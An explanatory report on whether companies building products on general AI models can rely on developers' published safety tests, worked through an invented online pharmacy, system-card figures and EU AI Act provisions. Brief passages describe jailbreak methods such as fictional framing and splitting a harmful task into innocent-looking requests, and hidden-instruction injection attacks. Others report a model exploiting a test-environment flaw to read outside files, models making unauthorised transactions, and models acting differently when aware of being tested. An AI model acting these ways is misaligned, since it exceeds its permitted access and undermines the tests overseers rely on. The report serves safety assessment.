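# Relying on a model developer's safety testing when building an AI system on a general model

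## The companies involved, the tests, and the meaning of reliance

Many companies that offer AI products build them on a general model, which another company trained for many uses and lets others build on. The company that trained the model, the developer, has usually run safety tests on it and published some of the results. The company that builds on it, the downstream company, adapts the model to a job such as answering customers or summarising case files. It changes the model, adds its own software and offers the product to people the developer may never have had in mind. The downstream company's engineers then have to decide how far they can still rely on the developer's tests, which becomes a legal question after an accident.

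Companies commonly build AI systems on other developers' models in 2026, though there is no good count of how many do. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, as IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The story drew on a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee, which found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. By August, people had published 151,448 modified versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's own count, printed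 in Fortune (2026), is above 300,000. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that downloadable models were still far from the norm at large companies, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

### The pharmacy

The running example is an invented online pharmacy that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders, deliveries and medicines. It downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. The model has 8 billion weights, also called parameters, which is a common size. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked roughly 1,500 open models and found that those with 7 to 9 billion parameters accounted for 33.8% of all downloads, more than any other size class. Automated systems that repeatedly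 fetch the same files inflate such counts, particularly for small models, so the figure is a rough guide to actual use.

The pharmacy fine-tunes the model on 20,000 transcripts of support conversations. It writes standing instructions, connects the model to a search tool for the pharmacy's documents, and buys a classifier from a specialist vendor to screen customers' messages and the model's answers. It runs all this on rented cloud servers.

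The assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a month, and 1,000 of them seek a harmful answer, such as how to get a prescription medicine without a prescription or how much of a painkiller would kill someone. That is about 33 of some 33,000 requests a day. This traffic is plausible for a real company, since Airbnb's models help to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day.

### How the parts work

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. For each transcript, the training software compares the model's predicted reply with what the human agent wrote, and shifts the weights slightly so that the agent's wording becomes more likely. It can adjust all the weights, or it can freeze them and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which the serving software loads together with the original model. Adapters are more popular. In one Hugging Face count of 134,553 Qwen derivatives,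 94,320 were adapters and 28,908 were fine-tuned models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that loading an adapter onto any version of the model other than the exact one it came from gives undefined behaviour. With either method, the model that answers the pharmacy's customers differs somewhat from the one the developer tested.

A wrapper is everything added around the model without changing its weights. The pharmacy's wrapper consists of the instructions and the document search. When a customer asks whether two medicines can be taken together, the software finds the relevant leaflets and gives the model passages from them, along with the instructions and the question. The model's input is therefore much longer than what the customer typed, and quite possibly unlike anything in the developer's tests. Some wrappers also give the model tools that let it take actions,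 such as canceling an order.

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It typically produces a score, and the surrounding software blocks any text whose score passes a threshold. Its performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags.

A harmful answer reaches a customer only if the request gets past the classifier on the way in and any tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the model, and the answer then gets past the classifier on the way out. The residual risk is the harm still to be expected after all safeguards have acted. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also treat these barriers as distinct, listing refusal training, prompt guardrails at runtime and content classification separately among possible safeguards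 against sexual deepfakes. The pharmacy made none of its three main barriers. It bought the classifier, and the refusals came with the developer's model, which the pharmacy then retrained.

### Who supplies what, and who can see it

| Party | What it contributes | What it usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The original model, its trained refusals, published test results | The transcripts, the instructions, the customers |
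| Cloud host | The computers that run the system | How the developer and the vendor trained and tested their models |
| Guardrail vendor | The classifier and its test results | How the pharmacy's fine-tuned model behaves |
| Pharmacy | Transcripts, instructions, documents, the decision to launch | Most of the training data and test details behind the model and the classifier |
| Customer | The request | Nearly everything above |

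Real arrangements don't fit neatly into five rows. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map the relationships between about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as a network because one organisation often holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, supplies models to others and operates a chatbot. A company may also act as its own host if it keeps the machines on its premises, as *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which the developer supplies both the model and the computers for fine-tuning, and the downstream company brings data and knowledge of its field. Such a developer has more opportunity to watch or restrict what its customers do to the model than one that has published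 the weights for anyone to download.

The gaps in the right-hand column matter more than the roles. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a downstream company may unknowingly weaken a model's safeguards because it has only partial knowledge of how the developer built the model. They add that the developer is unlikely to foresee every change that thousands of other companies will make. The chain exists because companies specialise, which makes the work more efficient, but Cen and colleagues observe that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce a system.

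### "Provider" and "deployer" in European law

The terms "provider" and "deployer" are easy to misread in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The July 2026 amendment did not change either definition.

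In the software industry, "provider" often means the company that sells access to a model, and "deploy" means to release something. Under the Act, the developer is the provider of a model. If the pharmacy offers its assistant in the EU under its own brand, it is the provider of a system, and it is also a deployer because it operates the assistant. A customer using the assistant at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) divides the actors further into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (who embed a model in a finished application) and deployers, and notes that one company can have several of these roles. The pharmacy is a fine-tuner, an integrator and a deployer. Whether its fine-tuning also makes it the provider of a new model depends on separate legal tests. The terms "developer" and "downstream company" avoid this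 confusion because they describe what a company did without implying which duties follow.

### What developers test

Developers' safety tests fall roughly into three groups, and a result from each supports a different conclusion.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Testers give it tasks with known solutions and count the successes. The tasks that matter for safety are dangerous ones, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program or working out a step in the production of a pathogen. If the testers tried hard to get the best out of the model, a low score is fairly strong evidence of safety on those tasks, because no phrasing of a request can extract knowledge the model lacks. But a low score helps the pharmacy very little, because the facts that could hurt its customers, such as the dose at which a common painkiller becomes toxic, are in ordinary reference works and perhaps in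 the leaflets that the document search gives the model.

Whether the model declines to answer matters more for the pharmacy. In a refusal test, testers send a fixed list of harmful requests and record the share that the model refuses. A careful version also includes harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a nurse asking about a maximum dose, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The result depends heavily on the list, since a model may reliably refuse requests about explosives but do much worse on requests about sleeping pills.

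In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, testers search for inputs that make the system fail instead of working through a fixed list. They wrap a request in a fictional story, split it into innocent-looking pieces, translate it, or let a program generate thousands of variants and keep the ones that work. The result is a set of failures and the amount of effort spent looking for them. The effort matters as much as the failures, because two people finding nothing in two days is little evidence of what someone could find in two months.

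All these kinds of results typically reach the downstream company in a model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, performance and known risks. They may not reveal how the model will interact with the other parts of the company's system. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that current audits overlook these interactions because they mostly examine general models in isolation or treat a finished application as a black box. In their imagined example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the combination a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response, so a passing complaint ends as a formal report. Testing the language model alone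 would not have revealed this failure, because the model did roughly what its input called for. The thought experiment shows only that such failures are possible, and how often they happen would have to be measured.

### Three senses of reliance

Suppose that, according to its model card, the pharmacy's model refused 98% of the harmful requests in a standard test. (Both the pharmacy and the figure are invented.) Saying that the pharmacy "relies" on this result could mean any of three things.

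Reliance could mean that the pharmacy uses the result as evidence. It prefers this model to a rival that refused 70% in the same test, and it looks up what the test contained. If the requests were about weapons and fraud, the pharmacy knows it has to write its own questions about medicines. It can do all this without assuming that the 98% result holds for the finished assistant. Reliance in this sense is hard to object to, and a company that ignored the information would be doing its job badly.

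Or the pharmacy could use the result in place of its own test. It would reason that if the model refuses 98% of 1,000 harmful requests a month, it will give about 20 harmful answers even before the classifier catches any, which is tolerable, so no further testing is necessary. This depends on transfer, the inference that a result from one system also holds for another. The inference works here only if the customers' harmful requests resemble those in the test and the fine-tuned model inside its wrapper refuses about as often as the original did. If the true refusal rate for the finished assistant is 80%, the number of harmful answers before the classifier catches any rises from 20 to 200 a month.

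Still, there is a case for using the developer's tests in place of one's own. Developers are generally well resourced, as Williams and colleagues note, and a pharmacy cannot repeat an expert study of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It will have to take some results on trust, but it is hard to know which ones still hold after the changes it has made.

The third possibility arises only after someone has been harmed, when the pharmacy cites the 98% figure in its defence. The argument is then largely about the pharmacy's own conduct. A claim for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, depends on what the pharmacy knew, what it could have found out and what it did about it. Reading the model card counts towards due diligence, the checks that a careful company makes before it relies on another company's product or claims. Even an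 accurate figure can fail as a defence if a careful pharmacy would have noticed that it described a different system. The pharmacy's reliance on a wrong figure can still help its defence if nobody in its position could have known about the error. Strict product liability applies to harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, so it leaves much less room for arguments about how carefully the pharmacy read the model card.

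## Judging whether the developer's safety tests cover the new system

A company that wants to use a developer's result in place of its own test has to judge separately whether each claim applies to its own system, because a single document may contain results from a dozen different set-ups. Developers of the most capable models usually publish their results in a system card, which is longer than a model card and also covers the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same weights with different safeguards, so a reader has to check which of the two each test used.

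Safety engineers knew long before language models existed that they can't list a system's hazards without knowing the setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it needs limits on the force it applies to frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. The car industry has a procedure for analysing a component independently of its use, but McDermid, Jia and Habli found it difficult in practice. For an electric motor, the analysts had to consider every arrangement of motors on wheels and axles, which was more work than analysing one actual car. The developer of a general model has the same problem, with far more possible uses to consider.

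### What to record for each claim

For every published result that it would like to rely on, the pharmacy fills in the following record.

| Item | What to write down | When the result transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Exact name and release, and the date of the card | The product runs the same weights |
| Safeguards | Standing instructions, classifiers and monitoring that were on during the test | The product has the same ones |
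| Harms | Topics on the test list, and what counted as a failure | Customers' harmful requests concern the same topics, and the company would count the same answers as failures |
| Languages and tools | Languages of the requests; tools and documents available to the model | Customers write in those languages, and the model has no other tools or documents |
| Attacker | Single messages, long conversations, or people or programs with a stated budget of time or attempts | Customers try no harder than the testers did |
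| Sample size | Number of requests or conversations, and the margin of error | The company could live with the bad end of the margin |
| Tester | The developer, a contractor or an independent group | Someone with no stake in the result got a similar one |

The pharmacy then marks each item as the same, different or unknown. A test result can still be useful when an item differs, because it's often clear whether the product will do better or worse than the test suggests. If the developer tested without a classifier and the pharmacy has one, the product will probably let through fewer harmful answers. If the test included the developer's standing instructions and the product lacks them, the pharmacy should expect worse results. If an item is unknown, the pharmacy can't tell how it affects the result and has to ask the supplier or run a test.

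Suppose the 98% refusal rate on the invented model card in the pharmacy example came from 49 refusals in 50 test requests. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 89% to almost 100%. At the lower end, the model would give harmful answers to about 110 of the pharmacy's 1,000 harmful requests a month, instead of 20. With 4,900 refusals in 5,000 test requests, the interval narrows to roughly 97.6% to 98.4%.

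A larger sample can still include few requests on the topics that matter to the new system. If the developer sent 1,000 requests and only 50 of them concerned medicines, all 20 failures could be among those 50. The model would then refuse only 60% of the requests that matter to a pharmacy, even though the published refusal rate of 98% would be correct.

### Three claims from a system card

Suppose the pharmacy had considered paying to use Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API before it downloaded anything. The API lets a company's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

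Anthropic sent the model single harmful messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages and measured the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. The share was 94.67% through the API without standing instructions and 99.53% in claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat app, whose standing instructions include safety guidance. Neither figure includes the effect of the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. The model failed 5.33% of the time without the app's instructions and 0.47% of the time with them, a roughly elevenfold difference. At the pharmacy's volume, that would mean 53 harmful answers a month without the instructions instead of 5 with them, if its customers' requests resembled Anthropic's test messages.

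The developer's safety tests probably don't cover the pharmacy's system, and the difference is unlikely to favour the pharmacy. Through the API, Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points lower than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal substances. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use. A charity that works with drug users might count those answers as successes, but a pharmacy probably wouldn't. The tests were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, so they don't show how the model would respond to a pharmacy's Spanish-speaking customers. The next release may not close the gap with Opus 5 either. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)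 for Claude Opus 5.5 again showed a slightly lower score than that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

For a company that sells painkillers, the results on suicide and self-harm matter more. The model scored 99.30% on single messages through the API. Anthropic also had another Claude model play a user over several turns, following a persona and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. The tested model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation in 60% of cases through the API and 94% in the app, with margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points. If those margins are 95% intervals and the conversations were independent, each score comes from roughly 45 conversations.

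The main weakness that Anthropic's experts describe is the model's tendency to acknowledge self-harm as a way of coping, in answers that otherwise discouraged it and pointed to human help. The 60% doesn't mean that the model gave out suicide methods in the other 40%. Still, a pharmacy that had read only the single-message score would have badly misjudged an assistant that holds whole conversations. Before launch, Anthropic partly corrected the problem by adding wording to the app's instructions. The pharmacy could copy that wording, since Anthropic publishes the instructions, but nobody has tested it alongside directions about deliveries and leaflets.

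The most thorough adversarial testing in the card concerns hacking. Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws, and never obtained a working attack from that model alone. This claim is specific enough to record because it includes the attacker's effort, the task and the outcome. It should reassure a pharmacy that worries about customers using its assistant to write malicious software, but it doesn't show how the assistant would handle questions about sleeping pills. The testers' most productive method is still relevant to the pharmacy. They split a task into requests that each looked harmless and never showed the model the overall aim. In four sessions this produced a working attack, with a weaker second model supplying the critical steps. A customer could use the same method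 to split a dangerous question about a medicine into several that look harmless.

All these entries also go out of date. Anthropic released a successor on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and a company that switches to it can't carry over the September figures. Safeguards can change even when the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% after release because too many harmless requests triggered them, while still barring work in fields such as toxicology. Sometimes the published figures are wrong from the start. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the health results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), nineteen days after publication, because it had misconfigured the test. A health company that chose its model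 during those nineteen days would have relied on the wrong figures.

Relying on the record also means assuming that a model behaves with customers as it does with testers. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal state linked a concrete choice to awareness of being in a test. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure comes from one kind of audit of one very capable model, and it would be a mistake to apply it to tests made up of single requests or to the pharmacy's much smaller model. It is still a reason to treat even a perfect match in the table as provisional.

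### The developer's app, its API and downloaded weights

The gap between 60% and 94% comes from a safeguard that exists in the app but not in the bare API. OpenAI likewise trains its models to refuse some requests, uses classifiers, and detects and disrupts misuse after it happens. The way a downstream company obtains the model determines how many of these safeguards it gets.

| Safeguard | Developer's app | API | Downloaded weights |
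| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals trained into the model | Present | Present | Present, until someone changes the weights |
| Developer's standing instructions | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Developer's classifiers | Present | Usually present | Absent |
| Developer's monitoring for misuse | Present | Usually present | Absent |

A safeguard may also work differently in the app and the API. Notebookcheck reported that when OpenAI's extra checks for Astra flag an action, ChatGPT asks the user to review it before continuing, while the API stops the task. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks will sometimes flag harmless work, so a pharmacy using the API would have to write software to handle the assistant stopping halfway through a customer's order.

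OpenAI has published test results with and without one kind of standing instruction, a confirmation policy that tells the model when to pause and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time without the policy and 7.4% with it. GPT-6 Astra made them 6.8% of the time without it and 4.3% with it. The policy is the default for OpenAI's own users. If the pharmacy builds on the API and lets its assistant cancel orders, the results without the policy are the relevant ones until the pharmacy has written and tested its own policy.

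Developers often publish results from tests run without their outer safeguards, because they want to know how the model itself behaves. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests this way, using difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. These rates overestimate errors in ChatGPT, but they are useful for comparing models and closer to what a builder starts with. A company that runs downloaded weights has only the model's trained refusals until it adds its own safeguards, and fine-tuning can weaken those refusals.

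Anthropic tells builders much the same. After reporting its child-safety results, it writes that "we encourage API developers to apply system prompt safeguards" (a system prompt is the model's standing instructions). After the suicide results, it urges API developers to apply "comparable safeguards and robust mitigations" wherever users may be in distress. Both passages advise adding protection, and neither mentions testing, but the pharmacy can't know whether its safeguards are comparable without testing them. The advice is also more specific than a contract's general disclaimer, because Anthropic published the scores with and without the app's instructions alongside the advice.

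### What the cards of downloadable models contain

Filling in the record is often harder for a downloadable model. OpenAI offers one called gpt-oss-safeguard, which labels content according to a policy that the user supplies, so the pharmacy could consider it as a guardrail classifier. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the multilingual test is MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam that professional translators put into 14 languages. The model did as well as OpenAI's ordinary gpt-oss models. The pharmacy can write "14 languages" in its record, but it has to leave the harms and the attacker blank because the exam involves neither. The result shows that the model can answer exam questions in those languages, but not whether it would flag a dangerous message about medicines in any of them. OpenAI says that it ran the test in a chat setting and did not directly assess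 classification under a policy. Without that caveat, a reader would have to know what MMMLU is to notice that it doesn't test the job the pharmacy needs done.

Many cards contain much less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 376 (75.2%) had what the study calls safety-specific fields, and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which states what users may not do with the model.

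The 75.2% is probably too high. It appears to rest on a keyword search whose terms include "capabilities", "availability" and any word beginning with "environment", so a card that mentioned a model's coding capabilities could count as having safety information. The 21.2% comes from a strict count. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the researchers left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would bring the share to about 40%, though a company that read only the card would not learn about the policy.

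Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in model cards. The number varied by developer, with cards from Meta and Google tending to contain more of the keywords and Qwen cards fewer. Counting keywords is a crude way to measure documentation depth, since a card can mention every risk and report no test. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that a model with millions of downloads must have decent safety documents because somebody would have complained otherwise.

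The study's main criticism is that safety sections often give only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and leave out the test protocol, the failures testers observed and the kinds of attack that get past the model's safeguards. With only these warnings, nobody can repeat the tests or apply the results to a product, and almost every row of the pharmacy's record would be blank. Many developers also train their models on the output of other companies' models and rarely disclose this in a standard form, so a downstream company can't tell where a model's refusal behavior came from.

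### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for downloadable models. The developer would state which other models influenced this one and how it trained the model to refuse requests. It would also describe how the model responds to a direct harmful request, a paraphrase, a fictional framing, a gradual escalation over several turns, and deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. The card would give the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another model graded the responses. It would also have check boxes for particular fields. The medical ones cover whether the model avoids giving treatment or prescription instructions, whether it refers users to professionals, and whether anyone tested it for medical harm. The developer would also list what it did not test, such as other languages or tool use.

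This would fill most of the pharmacy's record. The template also includes a notice that the safety properties apply only to the specific release, and a recommendation to evaluate safety again after any fine-tuning, at least with spot checks of the most important scenarios. Chae and colleagues make benchmark scores optional, which is debatable. They argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other models shaped it. That may be right for a researcher, but a pharmacy choosing between two models would learn more from how often each refuses questions about medicines than from which models shaped them.

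The paper also discusses more general objections. Disclosure rules have a poor record in consumer law, where people ignore privacy notices and nutrition labels. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are technically capable companies, which is plausible for Airbnb but less so for a small shop with one programmer. Developers also have an interest in making their own models look good, and a longer form gives them more room to do it. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platforms. They leave open whether better documents would reduce misuse. Apart from whatever documents the law requires, the card remains a proposal, but a downstream company can still send the blank form to its supplier as a list of questions.

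### Outside testers and auditors

Outside testing helps with the last row of the record. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house and used outside testers for selected risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and three firms tried to break the safeguards against hacking. During one external test, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. For GPT-6 Astra, the testing firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the previous model. This result matters for any product with document search, though less for the pharmacy's, which searches only its own leaflets. None of these outside tests concerned medicines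 or distressed customers.

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so it is too early to know exactly what the auditors will examine. At best, they could confirm three things that a downstream company can't check for itself: that the developer tested the version it released, that the stated safeguards were on, and that it reported the failures along with the successes.

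Even with an audit of the developer's controls, the pharmacy would still have to judge for itself whether the developer's list of harms resembles its own, because the auditor has no reason to look at the pharmacy's transcripts, its instructions or the languages its customers write in. In established safety engineering, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, independent reviewers examine the product in its setting, and they are generally more independent when the product could do more harm. The American arrangement has independent reviewers audit the developers instead, and only six of them. Alibaba is not one of the six, so a pharmacy that had downloaded a Qwen model would not benefit from these audits.

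## Information that EU law requires suppliers to hand over

A downstream company can ask its supplier for facts missing from its record, but most suppliers don't have to answer. The EU AI Act requires some of them to. Since August 2025, developers of general models have had to give certain documents to companies that build on their models. Suppliers to high-risk systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or emergency care, will have to provide more, but not before December 2027.

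### Documents for companies that build on a general model

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their systems, and to keep it up to date. As the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53* words it, the documentation has to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to comply with their own duties, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. (The Service Desk is the Commission's help site for the Act.)

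The list in the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII* is short. This is how much of the pharmacy's record it would fill.

| Item in the record | What Annex XII requires |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | Release date, architecture, number of parameters, versions of related software |
| Safeguards | The acceptable use policy; nothing about safeguards during tests |
| Harms | Nothing |
| Languages and tools | Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs; how the model works with outside software |
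| Attacker | Nothing |
| Sample size | Nothing |
| Tester | Nothing |

The item in the annex closest to safety testing covers the data used for training, testing and validation. The developer only has to give the type and origin of the data and explain how it selected and cleaned them, so it can supply everything on the list without disclosing any refusal rates.

The second section of Annex XI does cover test results, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then describe its evaluations and adversarial testing, but the pharmacy has no right to see that file, which the developer prepares for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for general models) and national authorities.

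Annex XII is only a minimum, though, and a company could base a demand for more on the word "limitations". The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes the duty as meant to help downstream companies understand what the model can and can't do. If a developer knows that its model often fails to refuse dangerous requests in Spanish, a company that doesn't know this hardly understands the model's limitations. This argument is good enough to put in a letter, but it supports a request for known weaknesses better than a request for the full test reports, because Article 53 also protects the developer's trade secrets.

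Some developers have promised more by signing the voluntary code of practice for general models, reprinted as the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025). The code has a transparency chapter on these documents. Signatories agree to answer a downstream company's request for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the company needs the information to integrate the model or comply with the Act. A company dealing with a signatory could attach to its request the blank safety card that Chae and colleagues propose.

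The pharmacy probably can't use any of this, because it downloaded its model. Article 53(2) exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model has systemic risk. A licence doesn't qualify under the Commission's guidelines if it forbids commercial use or requires large users to buy a separate licence. The pharmacy should read the licence before it writes to the developer, because a more restrictive licence may give it a right to more documents.

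### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

Fine-tuning could also make the pharmacy the provider of a general model, which would then have to write its own documentation. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* limit these duties to companies whose modifications substantially change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the company used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

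The usual estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each weight and each token, training takes about two operations to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Suppose the pharmacy's 20,000 transcripts average 1,000 tokens and the training software goes through them three times, which makes 60 million tokens. Suppose also that the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens.

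| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacy's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 60 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ |

The fine-tuning is about 83,000 times too small. Both calculations use the same 8 billion parameters, so the pharmacy could compare just the tokens. It would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 billion transcripts. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is one third of 10²³, which is still more than 11,000 times what the pharmacy used.

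This test measures how much training a company did, regardless of what the model learned. Researchers have removed most of a model's refusals with a hundred training examples or fewer. Training the pharmacy's model three times over on a hundred examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly one 17-millionth of the threshold. Changes to the wrapper involve no training, so they count as zero however much they alter the answers.

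The Commission set the threshold to keep companies that make minor changes outside the duties, and its guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach it. Computation is also a practical measure because a company can calculate it before it modifies a model, whereas it could argue for months about whether a change in behaviour is significant. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

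Lowering the threshold would improve safety less than critics suggest. A company that crosses it must document its modification but doesn't have to run new refusal tests, because the Act requires adversarial testing of models only for those with systemic risk. The more serious gap is that no provision of the Act expressly requires anyone to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning if the model has no systemic risk and the assistant isn't a high-risk system.

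### Taking over a system and making it high-risk

The rules are stricter for high-risk systems. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
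- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that uses a general office chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, has changed the chatbot's purpose. The employer takes on the full duties of a provider, even if it has written no code, and the company that supplied the chatbot is no longer the provider of that system.

The original supplier must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. The July 2026 amendment specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation. Failure modes are the specific ways a system goes wrong, such as missing a dangerous request after twenty turns of conversation. This part of the Act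 comes closest to giving a downstream company the developer's findings from adversarial testing, and the access would let the company check them.

A supplier can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The Act doesn't forbid a company from doing so anyway, but the company then has a high-risk provider's obligations and no right to the supplier's help under this paragraph.

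The paragraph also applies only to those who supplied an AI *system*. The pharmacy downloaded a model and built the system itself, so it has been the system's provider from the start and has no earlier provider to ask for this information. But if it sold its assistant to a clinic that then used it to rank emergency patients, the clinic would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the pharmacy would have to give it the documentation, the failure modes and the access for testing. The pharmacy can avoid that duty by excluding high-risk uses before the first sale.

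### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies parts for it to specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. In July, the European Union added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which also includes systems, tools, services, components and processes.

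A vendor that sells a guardrail classifier for use in a high-risk system almost certainly falls under this paragraph, because a classifier is an AI model and a component that the provider builds into the system. The wording makes no distinction between components that produce answers and components that block them. If the system isn't high-risk, this paragraph doesn't apply. Article 53 doesn't apply either, since a classifier that only labels text as safe or unsafe is hardly a general-purpose model, so the pharmacy has only its contract with the vendor to rely on.

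Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign an agreement, but this exemption excludes general-purpose models. The supplier of an ordinary open-source classifier would therefore be exempt, while the developer of the pharmacy's downloaded model would not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. It works as a classifier, but OpenAI derived it from a general model and it can still answer exam questions in 14 languages.

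The paragraph doesn't list what the agreement must contain, and the phrase about failure modes appears only in the rule for earlier providers. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that the more a component affects the system's risks, the more information a provider should be able to request. By that measure, the provider should be able to request a lot from a guardrail vendor, since it bought the classifier specifically to reduce risk. The pharmacy could reasonably ask for detection and false-positive rates in its customers' languages, the test procedure, and the kinds of disguised request that the classifier misses.

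A vendor has good reason to hesitate over the last item, because a list of successful attacks would help attackers. The vendor could disclose the types of attack and their success rates under a confidentiality agreement and withhold the exact wording of the attacks. Article 25(5) of the Act protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention the written agreement in paragraph 4. Schnurr points out that a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also covers suppliers' secrets under that agreement.

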